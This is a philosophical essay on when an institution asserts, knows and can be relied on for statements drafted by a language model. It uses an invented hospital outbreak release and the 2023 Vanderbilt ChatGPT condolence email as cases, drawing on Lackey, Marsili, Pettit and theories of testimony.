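This suits AI drafting because responsibility doesn't depend on how the words arose or whether the model can assert anything. When the trust gave its chief executive the power to speak for it, it took responsibility for what the chief executive would issue, including sentences the chief executive had not thought about.

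Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, proposes to explain group assertion entirely in terms of authority. On his account, people make a group assertion, alone or together, only if they exercise the authority to assert on a group's behalf. He rejects the standard division into coordinated assertions and assertions through a spokesperson, which he finds in Lackey, Ludwig and Marsili. The division misses some highly collaborative assertions by research groups, and it includes assertions by groups that are only proxies for an individual. A minister's staff who write a letter together in the minister's name seem to be such a group, since they coordinate closely but the claims in the letter are the minister's.

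The outbreak release also fits the standard division poorly. The trust's thousands of staff did not coordinate to produce it. Nor did any one person act as spokesperson in the ordinary sense, because the press officer chose the text, the medical director checked it and the chief executive signed it. If exercising authority is the test, the release counts as the trust's claim because these three issued it together under the trust's rules.

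### Five versions of the same afternoon

Suppose the trust's rules require the chief executive to approve any statement about an outbreak, and the same false sentence goes out in five ways. In the first three, the chief executive approves the release after reading it carefully, after skimming it for tone, or without opening it. In the fourth, a press assistant mistakenly emails the draft to newspapers before anyone has approved it. In the fifth, a model connected to the trust's incident records posts updates on the trust's website without anyone reading them first.

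The table below shows whether the sentence is the trust's own claim under the five philosophers' conditions. None of the philosophers discusses such releases, so the verdicts are extrapolations.

| Version | Lackey | Marsili | Ludwig | Paterson | Garibay Garcia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatory read it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signatory skimmed it | Yes, if the press officer meant it | Yes | Yes, though the trust might dispute details | Yes | Yes |
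| Signatory never opened it | Yes, if the press officer meant it | Probably | Yes, if wording is the press office's job | Yes | Yes |
| Sender had no authority | No | No | Not unless the trust endorses it, perhaps by silence | Not unless the trust accepts it | No |
| System published it | Only in an extended sense | Doubtful | Probably, for the gist | Probably | Depends on whether running the system exercises authority |

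The verdicts for the skimmed and unopened releases depend on how Lackey's conditions apply to several people at once. The chief executive had the authority but never formed an intention about the 214 patients, while the press officer had read the sentence and meant to convey it. Since Lackey allows a spokesperson to consist of several people, the two can plausibly satisfy the conditions together. If the press officer hadn't read the sentence either, nobody intended to convey it, and the first condition fails. That seems wrong, because the trust could then disown the claim by being more careless.

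All five agree that the trust had claimed nothing when the assistant sent the unauthorised email, but they differ about what happens next. Ludwig thinks that in many contexts silence counts as endorsement, provided that the principal clearly knows what was said and has had a chance to disown it. So if the trust saw the story in the evening papers and did nothing, the claim may have become its own by the next morning. Lackey resists making an assertion depend on later reactions, because an objection made years afterwards could then determine whether a group had spoken. But she holds that people can acquire authority when nobody objects. For example, someone who keeps speaking to reporters for a group of protesters eventually becomes its spokesperson. A press assistant who had sent out unapproved statements for months without complaint might therefore have had the authority, whatever the written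 rules said. The law has its own tests for who made a statement, and they may differ from all of these.

The accounts differ most on automatic systems. In a footnote, Lackey describes a committee whose three members each upload a different piece of information. Software combines the pieces and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view before any member knows what it is. Lackey says this is assertion only in an extended sense, because nobody intended to convey the conclusion and because the committee could learn it from its own report, whereas a group supposedly cannot learn from its own assertion.

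The second reason is weak, because Lackey also says that a lawyer can speak for clients about points of law they know nothing about, and those clients could learn something by listening. The first is stronger, and Paterson answers it only in part. She argues that the speaker need not be the one with the intention, but leaves open whether a speech act requires somebody to have one. Still, the people who set up the trust's system intended it to tell the public about outbreaks, and gave it the trust's website to do so. Paterson's idea of taking responsibility in advance describes that decision well.

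### Adoption, drafting and belief

This suggests that the trust becomes committed to the draft's claims when it adopts the draft, regardless of how the draft was produced or what anyone believes. One way to test this is to change one factor at a time.

Who drafted the false sentence makes no difference. The trust would owe the 43 patients the same answer if the press officer had typed it by hand, and would owe nothing if the model had written it in a draft that the press officer deleted.

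Nor do an institution's members have to believe a claim for the institution to make it. In Ludwig's example, a chess club will meet at the library if the location is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate, and it votes on each condition separately. A different third of the members thinks each condition is unmet, so each passes by two to one, and the club announces that the library meets all its criteria, although no member thinks so. Institutions clear documents in a similar way. At the trust, the medical director vouched for the clinical content and the press officer for the style. But the chess club at least voted on each condition, while nobody at the trust had checked the claim about the 214 patients. Whether an institution should make a claim on that basis is a separate question from whether it has made one.

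Belief is not enough either. Everyone on the infection-control team might be certain that a particular sink caused the outbreak, but the trust has not claimed this until someone with authority says so publicly.

A statement commits the trust only if the trust adopts it. The newspapers received the same words from the assistant as they would have from the chief executive, and the press officer believed the same things in both cases, but only the approved release commits the trust when it goes out. If the trust later endorses the assistant's email, it is committed from then on.

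Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives a reason why adoption has this power. When an authorised voice states what a group thinks, the statement makes that the group's attitude, because members have agreed to be guided by that voice, or at least acquiesced in it. A person who reports a belief and then acts against it can sometimes say "I misread my own mind", but a group can't use this excuse, because its voice wasn't reporting an attitude the group already had. The trust therefore can't say that it never really thought all the calls had been made.

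The trust can still say that it was wrong. Pettit allows groups to change their minds about beliefs, which depend on evidence outside their control. He thinks they can give up that right only for intentions. Adopting the draft gave the trust a position on the calls but did not affect whether anyone had picked up the phone.

The king is a possible counterexample, since a country can be bound by a declaration that it never chose to adopt. Today, a regulator with legal power to publish a correction in the trust's name would similarly commit the trust, as a minor speaker, against its will. This is compatible with the claim about adoption if adoption means issuing by someone with authority and doesn't require the organisation's consent, but it means that an institution's own claim can be one it doesn't want.

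### Is an unread commitment empty?

Someone could object that approving an unopened release commits the trust in name only. Committing to a claim means being ready to defend it, and nobody can defend a claim they don't know they have made. Paterson builds on the philosopher William Alston, who held that speakers must take on responsibility voluntarily and knowingly. A chief executive who approves an unopened file seems to know very little about what they are taking on.

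Alston's own comparison suggests a reply. The head of a department takes responsibility for everyone's work in it, including work they will never see, and must answer complaints about it. They need to know that they are taking charge, but not what every task is. The chief executive likewise knew they were issuing a public statement about an outbreak. Garcia-Godinez (2026) similarly grounds the responsibility of principals and proxies in their intentional participation, and approving a release is intentional even if the person approving it doesn't know what the fourth sentence says.

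The claim also had a meaning that did not depend on the chief executive. Any reader of English could understand it, and the 43 patients understood it well enough to know it was false. They could ask the trust for its reasons, and the trust would then have to open the call log, contact them and publish a correction. It would have these duties even if nobody there had read the sentence before someone complained.

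The objection is right about some cases. Readers can't hold anyone to a sentence so garbled that they can't tell what it means. If the model had supplied a statistic with no source, the trust might never find any reasons for it. The trust would still owe readers reasons, and would have to withdraw the figure if it couldn't find any.

The objection is more worrying for a habit of publishing unread text than for a single case. If Ludwig is right, a spokesperson's words commit a group only because people accept that spokespeople can speak for groups. One unread press release would not change that. But if hospitals regularly published text that nobody had read and disowned whatever turned out to be false, patients would have less and less reason to take a hospital's statement as its word. Eventually the chief executive's signature would no longer assure them that anyone had been called.

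## What must an institution know before it makes a claim?

The sentence about the 214 patients bound the hospital trust from the moment of release, but the trust had no right to publish it because nobody who worked on the release had evidence that the calls were finished. Philosophers use the term "norm of assertion" for a rule about what a speaker must know, believe or have evidence for to assert something properly. Someone who breaks the rule has still made an assertion and still owes reasons for it.

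### Knowledge, truth and good reasons

The current debate began in 1996, when the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that people may assert only what they know. He compared asserting something without knowing it to giving a command without the authority (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*).

Williamson's best-known argument that people should assert only what they know concerns lotteries. Suppose a draw has taken place, nobody has heard the result, and someone tells you, "Your ticket did not win." In a big enough lottery this is almost certainly true, yet it seems wrong to say it. Williamson's explanation is that the speaker doesn't know it. He also points out that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" could be true, but nobody could properly assert it. His third argument is that "How do you know?" is normally a fair response to a claim.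 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion calls this last argument the least compelling. "Are you sure?" is a fair response too, and by the same logic people could assert only what is certain.

The usual objection to Williamson's knowledge rule is that it demands too much. Suppose you look at a café clock, see 4.35 and tell a stranger the time. It is 4.35, but the clock stopped at that time days ago, so you were right by luck and didn't know. Your answer still seems proper. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the rule because of cases where someone speaks without knowledge and deserves no criticism. One case is Stella, a creationist teacher who recognises that the evidence favours evolution and so teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she can't know it. A press officer who privately doubts a claim,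 but issues it because the organisation's experts have good evidence, is in the same position.

Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, defends a weaker rule, that people should assert only what is true. His main evidence is that people properly make predictions without knowing they will come true. He attributes the oddity of the lottery claim to conversational norms that apply to all speech. In the standard counterexample, a friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say that you have a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just stolen it. Weiner's rule implies that you should have said you had no cat, which you would have thought was a lie.

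Lackey proposes that speakers may assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, whether or not they believe it. This rule covers the clock, the cat and Stella's lesson, but it doesn't explain why a false claim made on good evidence still seems defective. The Stanford entry reports Marsili's suggestion that truth is the aim of assertion, not a condition of being allowed to assert, so that a well-supported falsehood is permissible but unsuccessful.

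The original sentence in the outbreak case broke all three rules, but two changes to the case show how the rules differ. If staff had happened to reach the last 43 patients before the release went out, the sentence would have satisfied only the truth rule. If the press officer had opened the call log and found all 214 patients marked as reached because a nurse had ticked the wrong boxes, the sentence would have been false but well supported, and only Lackey's rule would have permitted it.

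Defenders of the knowledge rule say that the press officer with the faulty log acted improperly but reasonably, and so has an excuse. Critics reply that if good reasons are enough to protect a speaker from criticism, the rule should require only good reasons. Both sides would spare the press officer from blame and expect a correction from the trust.

Ordinary speakers seem closer to Lackey. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, gave people a story about Bob, who has good reason to think his colleague Jill drives an American car, although she has switched to a German one. In each country, 75% to 83% of participants thought Bob should say she drives an American car. In a second story, a man at an airport tells a traveller that the Paris flight leaves from gate 24. At least 96% in each country accepted his claim when he had found the flight in the departure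 list, but only 2% to 12% did when he had just a hunch.

Earlier experiments by John Turri had suggested that a claim must be true. In one, Maria's inventory lists a 1990 Rolex that she doesn't own, and participants overwhelmingly said that she should not tell a guest she has it. Reuter and Brössel noticed that Maria also knew her inventory was sometimes wrong. When they changed that detail and asked whether the claim was permissible, most people's answers fitted a rule that doesn't require truth.

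An institution probably needs better reasons for a claim when the stakes are higher. In an example from the Stanford entry, a host defrosts a curry and half remembers cooking it for a vegan dinner. The host may tell a guest who dislikes cheese that the curry contains none, but may not tell a guest with a deadly lactose allergy the same thing. The outbreak statement is closer to the allergy case, because an exposed patient who got no call might read that everyone exposed had been contacted, conclude that they were safe and ignore a symptom.

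### What it takes for a group to believe something

Philosophers devised these rules for individuals. The truth rule applies unchanged to organisations, but knowing something normally involves believing it, so applying the knowledge rule to them requires explaining what it means for a trust to believe that its staff have called 214 people.

On summative accounts, a group believes something when enough of its members do. How many is enough is unclear, and almost all of the trust's thousands of employees had no view about the calls. On non-summative accounts, members settle the group's belief collectively, for instance by agreeing to accept a claim, and may privately disagree with it. Frederick Schmitt's example of a criminal court, which appears in the London School of Economics piece *Who Knows?*, supports the second approach. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but their members need not exclude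 it from their private beliefs, so hearsay could convince every member while the court itself remained unconvinced.

Lackey objects that non-summative accounts let dishonest groups choose their beliefs. *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes Lackey's example of a tobacco company whose board members all know that smoking causes cancer but vote to accept that it is healthy. If the vote determines the company's belief, the company is sincere when it tells the public that smoking is safe. Lackey therefore holds that a group believes something when a significant percentage of its "operative members" do and their reasons, taken together, are coherent.

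What the trust believed then depends on who its operative members are. If they are the infection-control team, which kept the call log, the trust believed on the afternoon of the release that 43 patients had heard nothing. If they are the press officer, the medical director and the chief executive, it probably believed the opposite.

### The discursive dilemma

Even when everybody is honest, a group can vote for a conclusion that its members don't hold, as the chess club did when it approved a library that no member thought suitable. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and Philip Pettit later called it the discursive dilemma. Suppose the trust's policy is to declare an outbreak over when there have been no new infections for 28 days, the source is gone and every exposed patient has been tested. A committee of three votes on each condition.

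| | No new infections | Source gone | Everyone tested | Is the outbreak over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estates manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Infection-control doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes from the three conditions, no from a direct vote |

If the committee goes by its votes on the conditions, it announces something that all three members reject. If it takes a direct vote on whether the outbreak is over, its answer contradicts the three answers it has already recorded. Neither procedure is obviously right, but a committee that chooses between them has to notice the conflict. A language model drafting a statement from the minutes could easily combine the three majorities with the policy and write "The outbreak is over", and the members might never discover that they all disagreed with it.

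On a non-summative account, the committee may well believe that the outbreak is over, but it would still have poor reasons for saying so. In the table, each member is in the minority on the question they are best placed to answer. The estates manager knows whether the plumbers have replaced the sink, and the ward manager sees the new cases. An institution can therefore believe something by officially accepting it and still have no right to assert it.

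### When only the model has processed the evidence

Now suppose the trust connects its model to the call log. The model counts the entries and writes, "We have contacted 171 of 214 exposed patients." The press office publishes this without opening the log. The sentence is true, but it isn't obvious that the trust knows it.

Some philosophers think that a group can know things that none of its members know, partly because groups store and process information in devices. If so, an AI's reliability might be enough for an institution to know what it claims. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), a paper about scientific research, attributes a view of this kind to Ortmann, who argues that relying on AI requires only that its reliability has been established. The paper disagrees. On its account, depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody in the community understands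 the claim and others can question and contest that person. When no human understands a model's output, the community has nobody to question.

This objection is weak against the count of calls. Staff made the calls and wrote the log, so they can answer questions, and anyone with access can count the entries. The objection is much stronger if the model compares thousands of ward records and names a sink as the source of the outbreak, and nobody at the trust can reconstruct how it did so. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes the reliable transmission of truths from an understanding of why they are true. Here, a patient who asks how many people the trust has called needs only a reliable figure, but one who asks why the trust blames the sink needs an explanation.

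Even on the reliability view, someone must have established that the model is reliable at the particular task. A good record at summarising meetings is weak evidence that a model can tell a planned call from a completed one. In the original case nobody had tested this, and the model had no access to the log, so the trust learned nothing about the calls from the model's draft on either view.

### May an expert pass on what somebody else worked out?

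Lackey has argued that experts need more than knowledge to make a claim. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills 2024) quotes her example of Matilda, an oncologist whose patient Derek has had scans. The results arrive on Matilda's day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student in oncology training, reviews them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek the diagnosis. Lackey grants that Nancy's word may give Matilda knowledge, but thinks Matilda still should not have asserted the diagnosis. Her knowledge was second-hand, because it came entirely from Nancy, and isolated, because she knew almost nothing else relevant to it. As Derek's oncologist, she should have been able to at least partly explain or justify what she told him.

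Bird and Hills don't share this intuition. In one of their counterexamples, a haematologist's laboratory analyses blood samples and, when the analysis is straightforward, sends her only the result. She tells her patient that he is anaemic. Studying the data herself would have wasted a good deal of time and led to the same answer. They also argue that Lackey's rule leads to absurd conversations. Under the rule, Matilda could properly tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever Nancy knows is true, but not that he has cancer.

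Bird and Hills argue mainly from the division of labour in science. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, briefed the public on infections, variants and vaccines. He had analysed only a very small proportion of the underlying data, and nobody criticised him for that. The leaders of large research projects similarly announce results that their teams have established. If Lackey is right, much of this scientific communication is improper, which Bird and Hills find hard to believe given how successful science is.

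They suggest that the intuition about Matilda comes from expectations within a particular relationship. A congressional committee that invites a NASA manager to explain why the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up may feel cheated if he only repeats what a colleague told him that morning. It would not feel cheated if he fell ill and another expert, pulled from the audience to replace him, did the same. Patients who pay a specialist privately may expect the specialist to do the work in person, while patients in a national health service may care only that the system is reliable.

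Suppose the trust's medical director approves the sentence "No patient has become seriously ill" after reading an AI summary of sixty pages of ward records. The sentence is true and the summary accurate. On Lackey's view, the director should not assert it on that basis, even if the summary gave the director knowledge. Reading some of the records or having followed the patients' progress would help, because the director's knowledge would no longer be isolated. Even if a machine's summary isn't testimony, and so falls outside a rule about second-hand knowledge, Lackey's reason for the rule still applies, because the director could not explain the claim to a patient's family.

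For Bird and Hills, the director may make the claim if the summary provides knowledge. That condition is harder to meet than it might seem from their examples. The haematologist's laboratory sends her the underlying data whenever a result is difficult to interpret, so when she receives only the result, she can infer that the case was straightforward. An AI summary usually reads just as smoothly whether the records were clear or contradictory. Bird and Hills also treat judicious trust as part of expertise. The expert from the audience had watched his colleague work on the shuttle question for weeks, and the director would need comparable grounds for trust, such as a check of earlier summaries against the records. Neither their view nor Lackey's therefore permits reliance on an untested summary. If the system is well tested, Bird and Hills would let the director use its summary, but Lackey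 would not.

According to Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024), you can meet a challenge by referring it to the person whose testimony you relied on. Matilda can send Derek to Nancy, but the medical director and the press officer with the AI draft have no such person and can only go back to the records.

### Lie, bullshit, recklessness or honest mistake

When an institution had no right to make a claim, the fault may be anything from fraud to a slip. Readers can't tell which from the false sentence alone, because it depends on the state of mind of the people who issued it.

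Many philosophers define a lie as asserting what you believe to be false. Marsili argues that this is too narrow for groups, which often act under uncertainty. In an example loosely based on the run-up to the Iraq war, the members of the US National Security Council agree that Iraq probably has no weapons of mass destruction, though they can't rule out that it does. They hide the contrary evidence and issue a memorandum stating that Iraq has them. None of them fully believes the statement is false, but the council has clearly lied. Marsili's test is whether the group is more confident that its claim is false than that it is true. By this test, the trust would have lied if its leaders had seen the log, thought staff were unlikely to reach the other 43 patients by six o'clock, and published the sentence anyway. This would be so even if they expected no one to believe it, because on Marsili's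 account lying doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Marsili extends the test to intentions. If the trust pledges to call everyone by Friday while planning not to, it lies, even if it believes the patients will all ring the hospital first.

The test is harder to apply to a divided organisation, and Marsili leaves open how to combine members' conflicting degrees of confidence. Hyska imagines a drug company whose spokesperson guesses at a press conference that a pill is safe when crushed, while the board has seen confidential tests showing that it isn't. The company asserts something it disbelieves, and nobody notices at the time. The outbreak statement looks similar if the infection-control team's belief counts as the trust's. Read literally, Marsili's test would then make the trust a liar although none of its staff lied. Marsili notes that the definition may need refining for groups that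 honestly think they are saying something true, and this seems to be such a case. Lackey avoids the result by requiring an intention to be deceptive. Hyska worries that this makes evasion easy, because an executive could keep the spokesperson ignorant on purpose. An executive could do the same by giving the drafting model the plan but not the call log.

Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit* (2005), described a different fault, indifference to whether what one says is true. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it. In an example that Marsili adapts from Lackey, an oil company responds to criticism of the chemicals it is using on a spill by announcing that they are safe, though its managers don't know whether they are and never try to find out. The managers aren't more confident that the claim is false than that it is true, so by Marsili's test they haven't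 lied. A claim is bullshit if its truth made no difference to the decision to publish it. If the chief executive had wanted a reassuring number in the release and would have been equally happy with any other, the sentence about the 214 patients would have been bullshit, even if it had turned out to be true.

A reckless speaker can still care about the truth. They see a real risk that the claim is false, could reduce it, and make the claim without qualification anyway. Suppose the press officer had noticed that the minutes recorded only a plan, thought "they've probably finished by now" and kept the sentence. This would not be a lie, because the press officer would have thought the claim more likely true than false, but it would be reckless, because it would put other people's health at risk. A press office that has already caught its model presenting plans as results is in much the same position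 as Maria with her unreliable inventory. It is less clear whether simply knowing that language models make mistakes is enough to make an unchecked claim reckless. If it were, every unchecked AI draft would be reckless, even an announcement of new car-park charges. Recklessness must also depend on the stakes and the effort of checking, and here checking meant opening one log.

An honest mistake is a false claim that the speaker believed, cared about getting right and saw no particular reason to doubt. Some honest mistakes are reasonable, like the one based on the wrongly ticked log, and others are careless. The press officer in the invented case believed the sentence and checked the number against the notes, but the notes supported only the plan, so the mistake was honest but careless. Nothing in the case suggests that the medical director or the chief executive was any less honest.

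A false claim that began as a mistake can become a more serious fault after publication. The philosopher Michael Rescorla holds that there are no rules for making assertions properly, only rules for what speakers do afterwards, when they must defend a challenged claim or withdraw it. Even someone who thinks there are also rules for making assertions can accept that speakers must defend or withdraw them when challenged. Once one of the 43 patients rings to say that nobody has called, the trust has a specific reason to doubt the claim, and repeating it to a journalist without checking would be reckless. If staff then open the log, see 171 entries and let the press office repeat the sentence again, the trust is lying.

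## What can a reader rely on when a machine chose the words?

Staff at the hospital trust could check what had happened in the call log, but people outside had only the release. Suppose a woman reads it that evening. She spent two nights on the affected ward and has since noticed that her wound is red. The release says that all 214 exposed patients have been contacted, and nobody has contacted her. She believes the trust, as most people would, and concludes that she wasn't exposed, but she is one of the 43. Philosophers have several explanations of why it is normally reasonable to believe what others tell us, and these differ on whether it is reasonable when a press office publishes a model's wording unchanged.

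### Track records and default trust

David Hume thought that people trust testimony because they have usually found it to match the facts, which he called "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Social Epistemology*). Philosophers call the modern version of this idea reductionism, because it reduces trust in speakers to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists think you may believe a speaker only if you have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons don't ultimately rest on more testimony, and you have no good reason for doubt.

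The woman has some reasons of this kind, since the trust's appointment letters and visiting hours have always been right. Some reductionists describe such reasoning with Bayes' rule. If p is the claim that everyone has been contacted and S is the fact that the trust published it, then

P(p | S) / P(not-p | S) = [P(p) / P(not-p)] × [P(S | p) / P(S | not-p)].

Suppose she starts with even odds, and the press office would publish the sentence 90% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The ratio of those two rates is 18, so she should be about 95% confident. If a model drafts releases from planning documents and the false sentence gets through 30% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio falls to 3 and her confidence should fall to 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a reductionist cares about who chose the words only if it affects how often false sentences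 are published. If the trust connected its model to the call log and the model made fewer mistakes than a tired press officer, the woman would have more reason to believe the release.

The reader's evidence comes from the years when people did the drafting. The logo and tone stayed the same when the process changed, so she cannot know that her evidence is out of date.

Critics of reductionism say it sets too high a standard for ordinary people. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without checking their parents' record, and a traveller can reasonably believe a stranger's directions. Non-reductionists therefore hold that people have a default right to trust what they are told. In Tyler Burge's version, people may believe any claim they understand that someone puts forward as true, unless they have stronger reasons for doubt. On this view, a reader with no such reasons may believe the release,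 whoever drafted it.

Thomas Reid, writing in the eighteenth century, defended default trust on the grounds that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when a speaker is unreliable. Those dispositions give readers less reason to trust wording chosen by a machine. The press officer was honest, but that did little to make the sentence true, because the officer hadn't composed it.

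The usual objection to default trust is that it makes people gullible. Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook in which they have written, apparently in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt it, yet would be foolish to believe it. Machine text on an anonymous website is rather like the notebook, but the release is different because the woman knows a good deal about hospitals. Her default right to believe it would lapse if she learned something that made it appreciably less likely to be true. Whether learning that a model drafted it should have this effect depends on how often such drafts are wrong. Experiments on disclosure don't measure that error rate, only how readers react.

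### The speaker's guarantee

On both accounts, the release could almost be an instrument reading. Defenders of the assurance view think these accounts leave out the relationship between speaker and hearer. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this responsibility makes the words a reason to believe it. Unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence whatever its owner intended, a guarantee has to be given intentionally.

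*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) holds that a speaker S sincerely tells a hearer A that p if and only if A recognises that S, in asserting p, intends this very recognition to give A access to a prima facie entitlement to believe p, meaning one that other reasons can defeat. Suppose you ask someone the time and she says it is noon. If you give her word no weight, despite having no reason to doubt her or her watch, you slight her, which you would not do if you had merely overheard her telling someone else.

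Telling also gives the hearer a right to demand reasons, and to complain if there are none. In Hinchman's example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he is afraid of a row. He muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. He hopes she will come to believe it without being entitled to challenge him.

The trust addressed the public, which included the woman with the red wound, so on this view it invited her to rely on the release, even though the wording came from a model. But Hinchman's definition requires an intention about the particular claim, and nobody at the trust had that intention if nobody had noticed the sentence. One could say instead that the trust invited readers to rely on the release as a whole. That seems close to how readers treat official statements, and it makes publishing the text unchecked worse, because the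 trust asked readers for confidence it hadn't earned.

A speaker can also make a claim without the guarantee. In another of Hinchman's examples, someone says that philosophers discussed a paradox earlier than people think, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names a book. The speaker still asserts the claim but withdraws the guarantee. A hospital page that ends with "AI helped to write this, so please check important details" does much the same. That notice would be little help to the woman, who can't check the call log.

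The best-known objection to the assurance view is that an eavesdropper seems to have as much reason to believe a claim as the person it was addressed to. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. If she knows as much about your friend as you do, her belief seems just as well supported as yours, so it is hard to see what your friend's guarantee to you added. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, takes up the related problem of why a speaker's assurance should be a reason to believe anything, given that speakers also lie and say things they can't back up. He answers that the reason comes from the trust people place in what others tell them. Moran accepts that whether the reason is a good one depends on more than the speaker's say-so.

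The eavesdropper objection seems right about evidence, but if the shop turns out to be shut, your friend owes an explanation to you and not to Evelyn. The trust similarly owes the woman an explanation, but that won't help her if she has already ignored an infection. A guarantee protects her beforehand only if the prospect of having to honour it makes the trust check what it tells her.

### Reliable statements without belief

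According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of *Learning from Words*, Lackey's theory of testimony requires speakers to be reliable in what they say, not in what they believe. A statement must be of a reliable kind, must not be one that could easily have been false, and must be one that the speaker wouldn't have made had it been false. In one of Lackey's examples, Stella, a creationist teacher, passes on knowledge of evolutionary biology to her pupils without believing it herself. Lackey also imagines a compulsive liar whose misperceptions and lies cancel out, so that her reports about animals are nearly always true.

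This theory is the most favourable to AI drafting, because under it a well-tested model reading the call log could give readers knowledge even if nobody at the trust had formed a belief about the calls. The sentence about the 214 patients fails the theory's test, because the model worked from the plan and would have written the same thing whether or not anyone had made the calls.

Because of this, the woman wouldn't have known that everyone had been contacted even if staff had reached her and the other 42 just before publication. Sanford Goldberg illustrates this with Fred, a reliable man who on one occasion invents a story that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. By luck, the story is true. Wilma believes Fred on the same evidence as always, but she doesn't seem to know that Barney was there. Readers can't tell from a press release whether a claim was reliably reported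 or made up.

Lackey's theory also helps with unintended hints, such as "Our infection-control team contacted patients as soon as it identified the outbreak". One of Lackey's definitions of testimony is an act of communication that the hearer reasonably takes as conveying some information. If the woman reasonably takes the sentence to mean that the team reached everyone, the trust has testified to that in this sense, though nobody meant to and the trust may not have asserted it.

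### The thought behind the text

The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a more sweeping case against relying on machine wording. It argues that identical texts are not equivalent if different thinking produced them, because readers want to engage with that thinking. They want to ask what the writer considered and rejected, and to see the writer's view change. They also need to trace claims to their origin. If David shuns Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, he ought to know that both accusations came from Eve. The essay also rules out dismissing a false claim afterwards as machine output, because that corrupts the record by which people judge a speaker.

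The essay proposes a test for anyone about to publish AI-drafted text. If the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they shouldn't publish it. If they have investigated it, they can write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

A hospital trust meets several of the essay's demands. People remember what it has told them, so it stakes its reputation, although patients can't easily go elsewhere. It has a phone number and a complaints procedure, and the log lets staff trace a claim about calls to the people who made the calls. It can't offer a single train of thought behind its words, but many institutional statements lacked one long before ChatGPT. In 2002 the United Nations Population Commission, which has 47 members, released a report on twelve indicators such as population and infant mortality.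 The members had divided up the work, and in Deborah Tollefsen's account none of them believed certain combined claims until they read the finished report. Readers could still rely on it because somebody had researched each part, whereas nobody had researched one part of the claim about the 214 patients.

This sentence got through because it surprised nobody, so the test based on surprise wouldn't have caught it. The advice against publishing unsurprising text also suits essayists better than hospitals, which have to publish routine information such as visiting hours. The argument about tracing claims applies much better here. If a local newspaper and the council each had a model summarise the release, the woman would find the same claim in three places and might take the repetition as confirmation.

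A comment under the essay compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and anyone can easily check the disproof. The other is a collection of first-person stories about human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If both turned out to be machine output, only the number would keep its value.

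### Condolences, thanks and the Peabody email

Some institutional statements have the same weakness as the veterans' stories because they mainly express an attitude. "Thank you to all our volunteers" can be insincere, but it can't be false the way "Visiting starts at two" can. Condolences and apologies also belong here, although many statements both express an attitude and make a factual claim, as when a letter of condolence adds that the patient died peacefully.

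Expressive statements don't need original wording. People who receive a printed sympathy card know that a stranger wrote the verse, but the card still shows that someone thought of them and took some trouble. A volunteer who gets a thank-you letter also hopes that somebody noticed the work, but a well-phrased paragraph no longer shows that.

On 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College in Tennessee emailed its community after a gunman killed three students and injured five others at Michigan State University. The Los Angeles Times reported on the email in *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). The email urged people to "come together as a community to reaffirm our commitment to caring for one another". Associate dean Nicole Joseph,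 assistant dean Hasina Mohyuddin and a graduate student, Chenxi Zhu, signed it. A note in small print at the bottom read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023", using a term with which academics normally cite something a person told them in a letter or conversation.

HuffPost quoted Laith Kayat, a Vanderbilt student whose sister attended Michigan State, who saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about togetherness. Joseph apologised the next day, calling the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". According to the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023), Camilla Benbow, the dean of Peabody College, wrote on 18 February that the email had bypassed the usual review and that she and other administrators hadn't known about it. She announced her own review, and Joseph and Mohyuddin temporarily stepped back from their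 positions. The Hustler reported that both returned on 11 April.

None of the theories of testimony explains the anger, because nobody complained that the email had misinformed them. Joseph apologized, saying that the signatories believed in the email's message of inclusivity but that using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values. Many readers were offended even though the signatories may have believed what the email said.

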